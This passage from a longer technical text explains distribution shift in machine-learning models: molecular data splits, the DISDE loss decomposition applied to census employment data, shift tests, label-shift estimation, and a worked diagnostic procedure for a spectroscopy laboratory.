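Ethanol and propanol differ by one CH₂ group and share three patterns out of four, so their similarity is 0.75. Methanol and ethanol also differ by one CH₂ group but share only one pattern out of four, so their similarity is 0.25. Butanol has one more CH₂ group than propanol but the same patterns, so their similarity is 1. The measure is therefore rough, especially for small molecules and long chains.

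In a survey of experts cited by Valence Labs, about half considered two molecules different enough once their similarity fell below 0.4.

### Scaffold splits and clustering splits

A scaffold split is meant to test a model on new families of molecules. *The problem(s) with scaffold splits, part 1* (2024) explains that the definition of a family depends on the project, so most researchers use an automatic one, the Bemis–Murcko scaffold. The algorithm repeatedly removes every atom with only one neighbour until only the rings and the chains between them remain. For ethylbenzene, it removes the CH₃ group and then the CH₂ group, leaving the benzene ring.

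Molecules with different scaffolds can be almost identical. Replacing one carbon atom in a benzene ring with nitrogen gives pyridine, which is a different scaffold. BLOPIG's *A tougher molecular data split* shows two molecules that differ by one atom and have a similarity of 0.66, but a scaffold split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Guo and colleagues give the example of vorinostat and pyroxamide, whose activities on three shared targets have a correlation of 0.94. But three targets are too few for the correlation to mean much, and on one of them the pIC50 values differ by 0.9, an almost eightfold difference in concentration.

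Guo and colleagues' larger experiment is better evidence. They took 33,118 molecules that had been tested on 60 cancer cell lines and divided them into seven groups in four different ways. For each test molecule, they found the most similar molecule in the training set.

| Split | How it forms the groups | Average similarity to nearest training molecule |
|---|---|---|
| random | by chance | 0.717 |
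| scaffold | same Bemis–Murcko scaffold | 0.625 |
| Butina | clusters of similar fingerprints | 0.417 |
| UMAP | clusters after reducing fingerprints to fewer dimensions | 0.375 |

The scaffold split was only about a quarter of the way from the random split to the UMAP split. In *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction*, Fooladi, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared ten splitting strategies on eight other data sets and also found that scaffold splits were close to random splits. The median distance to the five nearest training molecules was 0.577 for random splits and 0.610 for scaffold splits.

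The choice of split also changed which model looked best. For one breast cancer cell line, Guo and colleagues took the 100 molecules that each model predicted to be most potent and counted how many were potent. For a random forest, the count was 97 with a random split and 43 with the UMAP split. For GEM, a graph network pretrained on 20 million unlabelled molecules, it was 94 and 67. GEM's advantage on the UMAP split may come partly from pretraining on molecules similar to those in the held-out clusters.

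Clustering does not always make a test harder. In *Chemical space separation*, Reimer, Do and Green (2026) compared random, scaffold and UMAP splits on eight datasets from MoleculeNet, a widely used collection of molecular data. The graph network Chemprop did significantly worse on UMAP splits than on random splits in five datasets, and significantly worse on scaffold splits than on random splits in four. On the BACE enzyme data, it did significantly better on scaffold splits, with an AUROC of 86, than on random splits, with 76. Its random-split score on BACE was well below every other model's, so training on those splits had probably gone wrong.

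Reimer and colleagues found no significant differences for the simpler models, but their test could not have detected any. They made five splits of each kind, so each comparison used ten scores. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten scores into two groups of five put the five highest in one group. The smallest possible p-value (the probability of so clear a separation if the splits were equally hard) is therefore 2/252, or 0.008. They then multiplied each p-value by 34, the number of comparisons, which gives at least 0.27, well above the usual significance limit of 0.05. Some of the differences were still large enough to take seriously. On Tox21, a set of toxicity tests, the random forest's AUROC fell from 81 on random splits to 76 on scaffold splits and 67 on UMAP splits.

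Reimer and colleagues also measured the similarity between training and test sets, and found no significant difference between the three kinds of split in three of the eight data sets. However, they averaged over all pairs of molecules, so close copies barely affect the result. If a test molecule has one exact copy among 1,000 training molecules and a similarity of 0.1 to the rest, its average similarity is 0.101, although its similarity to the nearest training molecule is 1.

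### Molecules without rings

The Bemis–Murcko algorithm removes every atom of a molecule with no rings. All such molecules share the same empty scaffold, so ethanol and a long fatty acid end up in one group. *Empty scaffold allocation bias in molecular distribution shift evaluation* counts these molecules in common data sets. They make up 50% of FreeSolv (hydration energies), 28% of ESOL (solubility) and 23% of Tox21, but only 0.1% of the lipophilicity data.

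Models do much worse when the whole group is held out. The typical error on numerical labels was 1.5 times as large as on ordinary test sets, and the median AUROC for classification fell from 72 to 60. The distribution of labels often shifts too. For example, the share of substances that corrode the eye differs by 63 percentage points between molecules with and without rings.

Some software for making hard splits puts most molecules without rings in the test set, even though the user didn't ask for this. In data on how chemicals build up in living things, 17% of the molecules had no rings, but after a split with the program DataSAIL they made up 2% of the training set and 82% of the test set. The proposed fix is to cluster the ringless molecules by fingerprint and distribute the clusters among the training, validation and test sets, leaving the other molecules where they are.

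The opposite can happen when the group is too large for the test set. Reimer and colleagues put 20% of each data set, within 1 percentage point, in the test set. If their software treated all ringless molecules as one group, as is usual, that group could never fit in the test set for FreeSolv, ESOL or Tox21. Every test molecule would then have had a ring, while up to 62% of the training molecules had none. These are three of the four data sets on which Chemprop did significantly worse with scaffold splits, and on the fourth, lipophilicity, its error rose by only 8%. Much of the apparent difficulty of new scaffolds may therefore come from how the split handles molecules without a scaffold.

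### Choosing the split that matches the intended use

Whether a harder split is more realistic depends on how the model will be used. A chemist who makes small changes to a known drug needs accurate predictions for close relatives of the training molecules, while a team that screens a library of millions needs them for molecules much less similar to the training set.

Tossou, Wognum and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Molecular Out-Of-Distribution* (MOOD, unrelated to the crystal study of that name), use this difference to choose a split. They measure how far the molecules in the intended use lie from the training set, and do the same for the test molecules of several candidate splits. They then choose the split whose distribution of distances is closest to that of the intended use.

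In Guo and colleagues' data, the average distance to the nearest training molecule is 0.28 for the random split, 0.38 for scaffold, 0.58 for Butina and 0.63 for UMAP. A team whose candidates have an average distance of 0.3 should use the random split, because the UMAP split would make its model look worse than it is. If the average is 0.6, Butina and UMAP are both close, and the team would have to compare the full distributions of distances to choose between them.

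Tossou and colleagues found that the shifts that occur in real use can lower a model's performance by up to 60% and make its uncertainty estimates up to 40% less reliable. Both figures are maximums, so typical losses are smaller. Their method for choosing a data split matches only distances between inputs. If the new molecules come from a different assay, the split can match those distances exactly and still fail to reproduce the change in labels.

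### The applicability domain

Chemists have long stated an applicability domain for their models, the kinds of molecules for which they consider the predictions reliable. A simple version sets ranges, for example by accepting only molecules that weigh no more than the heaviest one in training. But if the training set contains only light molecules with many oxygen atoms and heavy ones with few, these ranges also accept heavy molecules with many oxygen atoms. A rule based on distance, such as requiring a similarity of at least 0.4 to some training molecule, avoids this problem.

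Such a rule is useful only if error grows with distance, as it generally did in Reimer and colleagues' experiments. They used a method called SPECTRA to make a series of splits with less and less similarity between training and test molecules, and Chemprop's performance fell as similarity decreased in all eight data sets. However, SPECTRA reduces similarity by removing molecules, so the training sets also became smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

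The results from the study of ringless molecules were more mixed. For each task, the study compared how much similarity to the nearest training molecules fell with how much performance fell. The rank correlation was 0.78 among 16 tasks with numerical labels from a collection of drug properties. Among 21 such tasks from MoleculeNet, it was 0.35, which could be due to chance. For classification tasks, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.09, respectively. Distance from the training molecules therefore helps predict the drop in performance for some properties but barely helps for others.

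The result also depends on how one measures distance. Fooladi and colleagues ranked their splits by fingerprint distance and by a distance that compares molecules as graphs, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.62. *Molecular deep learning at the edge of chemical space* proposes a measure based on the model itself. The network learns both to predict a property of a molecule and to reconstruct the molecule from its features. If the reconstruction is poor, the molecule is considered unfamiliar. Across more than 30 data sets, this measure reliably predicted how well classifiers performed.

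No measure based only on the molecule can detect every prediction error. Changing a single atom sometimes greatly alters a molecule's activity, so a prediction can be badly wrong even when the training set contains a very similar molecule.

### Tests on newly measured compounds

The compounds in held-out splits already have labels, so researchers can adjust their models, knowingly or not, until the scores improve. Making predictions before the measurements avoids this. Guo and colleagues observe that many models did very well on popular benchmarks, but only a few led to the discovery of new molecules with a strong effect on whole cells. They attribute this partly to benchmarks that are too easy. In the study of unfamiliarity, the team used its score to choose molecules for laboratory tests on two kinases, a common type of drug target, and discovered seven compounds.

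In a blind challenge, teams submit predictions before anyone has measured the answers. *This Week In Cheminformatics*, a newsletter, describes one on Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein. Four of the seven winning methods relied purely on physical calculations of how a molecule fits the protein. The newsletter suggests that such calculations work better than pattern-matching for a rigid, polar binding site like this one. They don't depend on having seen similar molecules, so they may have an advantage when new molecules differ greatly from the training data. But the result is weak evidence without knowing what share of all the teams used only physics. If that share was also four in seven, we would expect four physics-only winners by chance.

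The Mac1 result also cannot confirm or overturn a benchmark ranking, such as the one between the random forest and GEM, because that would require the same models to predict the same new compounds. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the ranking would depend on the compounds. The random forest would probably do about as well as GEM or slightly better on close relatives of the training molecules, while GEM would probably do better on unfamiliar ones.

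## Employment records from two states: finding which shift caused a drop

Ji and colleagues knew what was new in each of their drug tests because they had built the splits themselves. Someone who uses a model usually sees only that its accuracy has dropped. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) started from such a drop and looked for its cause. Their main example is a model that uses census records to predict whether a person has a job. Trained on records from West Virginia, it was right for 70% of other people there but only 61% of people in Maryland.

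The right fix depends on what caused the drop. If Maryland has more of the people the model already found hard to classify, giving such people more weight in training may be enough. If people with the same recorded characteristics have jobs at different rates in the two states, the model needs new labels or new variables. If Maryland has kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, someone has to collect records of them.

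### Changing one thing at a time

Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution, where the model is used. For a fixed model, let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the average loss on examples with input x from P and Q, respectively.

One could separate the effect of new inputs from that of new labels by averaging R_P over Maryland's inputs. But R_P(x) has no value for an input that never occurs in West Virginia. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the states on a shared distribution S, which covers only inputs that occur in both. Adding and subtracting the averages over S gives

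$$E_Q[R_Q] - E_P[R_P] = \big(E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]\big) + E_S[R_Q - R_P] + \big(E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The method is called distribution shift decomposition, or DISDE. Its three terms, in order, are:

- **Familiar-input term:** how much harder the shared inputs are than the training inputs, with the old relation between inputs and labels.
- **Relation term:** how much the loss changes on the same inputs when the relation changes. This measures the effect of concept shift.
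- **New-input term:** how much harder the target inputs are than the shared ones, with the new relation.

If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x in training and in use, the shared distribution is

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

This is zero wherever p or q is zero, and largest where both are large. Other formulas, such as the smaller of p and q, also have these properties. Cai and colleagues found that the choice of formula had little effect on their conclusions.

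### Weights from a domain classifier

Nobody can collect records from S, because it describes no real population. DISDE imitates it by reweighting the records from the two states:

1. Train a domain classifier to predict which state a record comes from, using only the inputs. With equal numbers of records from each state, its ideal output is the probability π(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)) that the record comes from the target.
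2. Weight each training record by π(x) and each target record by 1 − π(x). Both sets of inputs then follow S.
3. Compute the weighted average loss in each set, which gives the two averages over S.
4. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

A West Virginian's record therefore gets a lot of weight if it looks typical of Maryland and almost none if it could only be from West Virginia. Correcting the weights accounts for any difference in size between the two sets. The classifier should score only records it didn't see in training.

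The domain classifier doesn't need employment labels, but step 3 does. DISDE is for users who have enough labelled target records to measure a model's performance but too few to train a new one.

### A rise from 7% to 24.4%

Suppose the inputs fall into three groups:

| Group | Share of training data | Error in training | Share of target data | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 0% | – |
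| B | 40% | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| C | 0% | – | 60% | 30% |

The average error is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10% = 7% in training and 0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 30% = 24.4% in use. Only B occurs in both, so the shared distribution consists entirely of B. The familiar-input term is 10 − 7 = 3 points, because the easy group A is no longer included. The relation term is 16 − 10 = 6 points, and the new-input term is 24.4 − 16 = 8.4 points.

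The 8.4 points don't explain why the model does badly on C. The group may be unfamiliar to the model, or it may be hard to predict even for a model trained on it. The training data also has no examples from C, so there is no earlier relation between inputs and labels to compare with the new one.

The boundary between the two input terms is partly arbitrary. In the earlier example, a model gets 5% of small molecules and 30% of large ones wrong, and the mix of small to large changes from 90/10 to 30/70. The shared distribution S is 72% small and 28% large, with an average error of 12%. The rise in error from 7.5% to 22.5% splits into 4.5, 0 and 10.5 points. If S instead uses the smaller of p and q, the terms are 3.75, 0 and 11.25. Both times the new-input term is the largest, although both sizes of molecule occur in training.

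### Education and employment

For the move from West Virginia to Maryland, the familiar-input term was 0.8 points, the relation term 6.3 and the new-input term 1.4. The relation term accounts for about three quarters of the loss. Its standard error was about 1 point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The familiar-input term was too small to distinguish from zero.

Cai and colleagues left education out of the inputs. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. Suppose that among people with otherwise identical records, 80% of graduates and 60% of non-graduates have jobs. If 20% of such people are graduates in West Virginia and 40% are in Maryland, their employment rates are 64% in West Virginia and 68% in Maryland. P(Y|X) therefore differs between the states when X excludes education, even though education has the same effect in both.

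The experimenters added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, which raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. This is good evidence that DISDE can recover a cause that they had deliberately introduced. In ordinary use, however, a large relation term would not show which variable is missing, so the modeller would still have to guess.

Two more experiments changed the ages in the training data. When the model learned only from people aged 25 or under, the new-input term was 17.2 points and the other two were close to zero. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but overrepresented young ones, the terms were 2.0, 0.3 and 5.2 points, and reweighting the existing records raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Reweighting had not helped with McGaughey and colleagues' chemical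 data. It probably helped here because the employment model was very simple and could not fit young and old people equally well.

Cai and colleagues interpret the larger familiar-input term in the second experiment as a sign that reweighting may be enough. But the new-input term was still the largest, even though the training data included every age. Checking directly whether the difficult inputs occur in the training set is a better way to choose between reweighting and collecting data.

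### A relation term created by training

DISDE can also use a network's internal features in place of the raw inputs. Cai and colleagues did this for networks that identify land use in satellite images. They trained the networks on images from before 2013 and tested them on images from 2016 onwards. They compared ordinary training with the feature-matching method DANN.

| Term (percentage points) | Ordinary training | DANN |
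|---|---|---|
| familiar-input | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| relation | 0.0 | 5.3 |
| new-input | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| total loss | 7.4 | 7.0 |

DANN reduced the two input terms from 7.4 to 1.7 points, as it was designed to do. But images with similar features now had different labels in the old and new data, so the total loss barely changed. The same problem occurs in the number-line example by Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, where matching two sets of inputs perfectly made every answer on the target wrong. The training method can therefore produce a large relation term between features and labels, even if the meaning of the labels hasn't changed.

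### When the labels do not overlap

DISDE can also be run on labels instead of inputs, with p(y) and q(y) in place of p(x) and q(x). This works for a partial label-range shift. Suppose the labels are spread evenly from 0 to 8 in training and from 0 to 10 in use, so the shared distribution runs from 0 to 8. The average error is 0.5 in training. In use it is 0.6 for labels up to 8 and 2.0 above that, so the overall average is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.88. Of the 0.38 rise, 0.10 comes from a change among examples with familiar labels and 0.28 from the new labels.

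If the new labels run from 9 to 10, however, p(y)q(y) is zero everywhere, so there is no shared distribution and the split is undefined. Cai and colleagues state that the method is not valid without shared support. A program may still print three numbers, because a domain classifier rarely outputs exactly 0 or 1. If it gives one training example a probability of 1% and another 0.1%, the first counts ten times as much, although the correct weight for both is zero.

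Going back to the inputs does not solve the problem, because if a fixed rule determines the label from the full input, examples with different labels must have different inputs. When the label ranges don't overlap, the inputs don't either. A coarser description of the inputs can restore the overlap, but the resulting split is misleading. In Sugiura and Mizoguchi's layered compounds, for example, many host materials probably occurred with both ordinary and extreme energies. Splitting the error by host alone would attribute much of the rise to the relation term, as if the DFT energies of the same compounds had changed.

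Chen and Xia's bound has a definite value even when old and new inputs don't overlap, because it pairs them and compares their labels. They applied it to enzymes, training on 60 families and predicting the temperature at which mutated enzymes from 120 other families lose their structure. The estimated bounds tracked the actual errors fairly well, and Chen and Xia attribute the failures to a large concept shift between families.

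The measure does not cleanly separate the shifts when the training and new input ranges are far apart. Suppose the rule is y = x, with training inputs spread evenly from 0 to 8 and new ones from 9 to 10. However the training and new inputs are paired, the average label difference is 9.5 − 4 = 5.5, so the measure gives a concept shift of 5.5 even though the rule is the same.

### What a two-sample test can show

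A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs could plausibly come from the same distribution. One version uses a domain classifier. Suppose it predicts the source of 200 unseen inputs, half from each set. If the distributions are the same, its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard error of 3.5 points, so an accuracy of 60% would be strong evidence of a shift. Another common version, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the averages of many functions of the inputs.

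Such tests need no labels, but they assume that the examples were drawn independently. Near-copies of the same molecule violate this assumption and make the result look more certain than it is. With enough data, the tests also detect differences too small to matter.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) shows that a test can detect a shift without indicating how much harm it does. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020 and tested them on data from after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each model returned a set of possible answers intended to include the right one 90% of the time. The share of sets that included it fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and 77.1 in another. MMD and a classifier test detected a shift in all eight tasks, and the strength of the shift had a correlation of at most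 0.19 with the size of the fall. Eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a test that is positive for every task can't distinguish the models that failed from those that didn't.

How much the model relied on a single feature was a better guide. This reliance had a correlation with the loss of 0.83 for one kind of boosted trees, but only 0.30 for random forests.

A two-sample test also can't distinguish new kinds of input from familiar ones recorded differently. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros. Only the first change makes customers more likely to leave.

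Leest and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the model's performance without new labels. Importance weighting gives more weight to old customers whose recorded activity is now more common. Optimal transport pairs new records with old ones and assumes paired records have the same label. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted leavers who leave with the share of leavers the model identifies.

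| What changed | Assuming no loss | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| activity became zeros in half the records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the change it assumes. When both changes happened, assuming that performance had not changed was more accurate than using either method. Leest and colleagues therefore use records of events in the data pipeline, such as a failed table join, and reproduce the same fault in old labelled data. The equivalent in a laboratory is a note of which instrument produced each spectrum.

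### Estimating the new class proportions

If only the class proportions have changed, a classifier's own predictions are enough to estimate the new ones. The method comes from Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. It uses a confusion matrix C, whose entry C_ij is the share of old examples that the classifier puts in class i and that really belong to class j. If μ_i is the share of new examples it puts in class i, then, in the notation of *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020),

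$$w = C^{-1}\mu$$

where w_j is the new proportion of class j divided by the old one.

Suppose half the training compounds are active. The classifier calls 90% of active compounds active, and also 20% of inactive ones. In a new library, it calls 27% of compounds active. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.10 \\ 0.05 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \begin{pmatrix} 0.27 \\ 0.73 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 1.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

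The estimated share of active compounds is 0.2 × 50% = 10%, far below the 27% that the classifier labels as active. The classifier can be inaccurate as long as C has an inverse. C has no inverse if the classifier is equally likely to label active and inactive compounds as active.

The method requires P(X|Y) to stay the same, so it fails when new labels appear. Suppose the library is 10% active, 70% inactive and 20% compounds that interfere with the assay, a class absent from training. If the classifier classifies 80% of the interfering compounds as active, it classifies 0.09 + 0.14 + 0.16 = 39% of the library as active. The formula then gives 27% active compounds instead of 10%, a plausible number that doesn't reveal the error. Adding a column for the new class doesn't help, because without training examples the column contains only zeros and C has no inverse. The same happens if one divides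 numerical labels into intervals and adds an interval beyond the training range.

Class proportions are still worth checking early. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks. A method's accuracy on familiar data and the change in label proportions together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on new data. That figure comes from only 15 shifts, all chosen because good models lost accuracy under them, and it doesn't prove that the change in proportions caused the loss. Methods designed for label shift did not eliminate the loss of accuracy on new data.

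### A few labelled cases

Detecting a concept shift directly requires labels from the target, but a small sample is enough for a rough estimate. With 32 labelled people from Maryland, the measured accuracy would have a standard error of 8.6 points, about as large as the drop. With 1,000 people, the standard error would be 1.5 points. The sample must also be random. For example, a laboratory that measures its easiest compounds first will underestimate the loss in accuracy.

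A sample too small to diagnose a shift may still help a model adapt to it. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, studied 7,650 cases in which a model trained in one US state was used in another. They wrote census records as text, turned the text into features with a language model, and trained small networks on those features. Fine-tuning on 32 labelled people from the new state improved predictions of public health insurance by 1.2 points on average. In the 500 cases with the largest relation terms, measured with DISDE, the gain was 5.4 points. Zeng and colleagues used another 32 labelled people to choose settings, so the method needed 64 labels per state.

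### Looking inside the average

An average drop can hide a large loss in one group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pair of tests called SHIFT. The user chooses the smallest group and the smallest loss that matter. SHIFT tests whether any group at least that large lost more than that amount, either because its inputs changed or because the relation between inputs and outcome did. If so, further tests look for a few variables that could explain the loss. SHIFT uses one part of the data to find a candidate group and the rest to test it, so that the search doesn't produce false alarms.

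The clearest result concerns a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it was moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. In a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients, changes in the inputs lowered accuracy by 15.4 points. SHIFT identified the number of emergency visits as an explanation for both the input change and the relation change. Singh and colleagues checked the records and found that the hospitals had extracted this number differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer found a significant loss from changed inputs. The problem was at least partly a form shift, and the repair needed no new labels.

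In another case, Singh and colleagues moved a model of public health insurance from Nebraska to Louisiana. An update limited to the affected group and to demographic variables raised the AUROC from 69.2 to 74.8, while full retraining raised it to 73.0. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the limited update works better than full retraining.

SHIFT considers only groups that occur in both data sets, so it could not pick out group C in the worked example. It can also miss real losses. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each distribution, it detected 56% of relation changes limited to one group, although two standard tests detected at most 26%. When searching for explanations, SHIFT keeps every variable that the data don't rule out, so a small data set leaves too many candidates.

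### Checking the repair on old data

Retraining on new data can make a model worse on the old kind. *TRACE*, by Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), puts an upper limit on how much the error on old data changes when a new model replaces the old one. The limit is a sum of four parts:

- the gap between the old model's error on its training set and its error on further old data
- the same gap for the new model on new data
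- the difference between the two models' errors on their own training sets
- the difference between the new model's errors on old and new data.

Anjidani and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier of DomainNet photographs on sketches in 20 ways. A score based on TRACE had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the increase in error on photographs, and it perfectly separated harmful updates from harmless ones at one threshold. A simple score based on the highest class probability did almost as well at that threshold, with an AUROC of 98. TRACE assumes covariate shift and gives no guarantee under label or concept shift. A laboratory that has kept a labelled test set can measure the change in error directly and doesn't need TRACE.

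### An order for the tests

Credit-risk analysts already test for possible causes in a fixed order. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests whether a change in the mix of borrowers explains a scoring model's decline, then whether covariate shift does, and attributes the rest to concept drift. Anything the earlier steps miss therefore counts as concept drift, including errors on unfamiliar inputs. Chemists can often avoid this problem by measuring old samples again.

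Suppose a laboratory predicts the water content of powders from near-infrared spectra. The training powders are lactose and cellulose with 0% to 8% water. On new samples, the mean absolute error rises from 0.30 to 1.10 percentage points. The laboratory has a new spectrometer and has switched its reference method from titration to weight loss on drying. Some new samples are starch, and some contain more than 8% water. The laboratory has labels for 400 new samples and has kept 30 old powders in sealed containers.

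1. **Form shift.** Scan the 30 old powders on both spectrometers and use the pairs to convert the new spectra. This comes first because a new instrument can make every sample look unfamiliar. The error falls to 0.74.
2. **Concept shift.** Analyse the old powders with both reference methods on the same day, since powders take up water from the air. Drying also removes other volatile substances and gives values 0.2 points higher. Subtracting 0.2 from the new labels lowers the error to 0.62.
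3. **Label-range shift.** Compare the corrected labels with the training range. Doing this before step 2 would misplace a sample with 7.9% water, which drying measures as 8.1%.
4. **Category shift.** List the kinds of powder absent from training, and check whether the training data cover the converted spectra. Then report the error separately for each combination of powder and range.
5. **What remains.** Run DISDE on the samples with familiar powders and familiar labels, where the shared distribution exists.

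Steps 3 and 4 give this table:

| New samples | Share | Mean absolute error | Contribution to the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| familiar powder, up to 8% water | 50% | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| starch, up to 8% water | 20% | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| familiar powder, above 8% water | 20% | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| starch, above 8% water | 10% | 1.30 | 0.10 |

Each group's contribution is its share times the amount by which its error exceeds 0.30, and the contributions add up to the remaining rise of 0.32. Water above 8% adds about 0.7 to the error for both familiar powders and starch, and starch adds about 0.3 in both water ranges. The next labels should therefore come mainly from wet samples, including some wet starch.

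In step 5, the familiar samples have an error of 0.34 instead of 0.30. If DISDE divides this 0.04 increase into terms of 0.03, 0.00 and 0.01, most of the increase comes from a changed mix of familiar samples. A large relation term would instead suggest that the first two steps missed something, such as an unrecorded change in temperature or particle size.

The laboratory should complete steps 1 and 2 before judging either correction. If the new spectrometer raised every prediction by 0.2 and the new reference method raised every label by 0.2, the two changes would cancel, and correcting only one would make the error look worse.

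Without labels for the new samples, the laboratory could still do steps 1 and 2 on the old powders and look for unfamiliar kinds of powder. It could use an applicability domain to detect unusual spectra. It would need a rough independent estimate of water content to find the samples above 8%, because the model's predictions might never go above 8%. This estimate would play the same role as the quick approximations used for forces.
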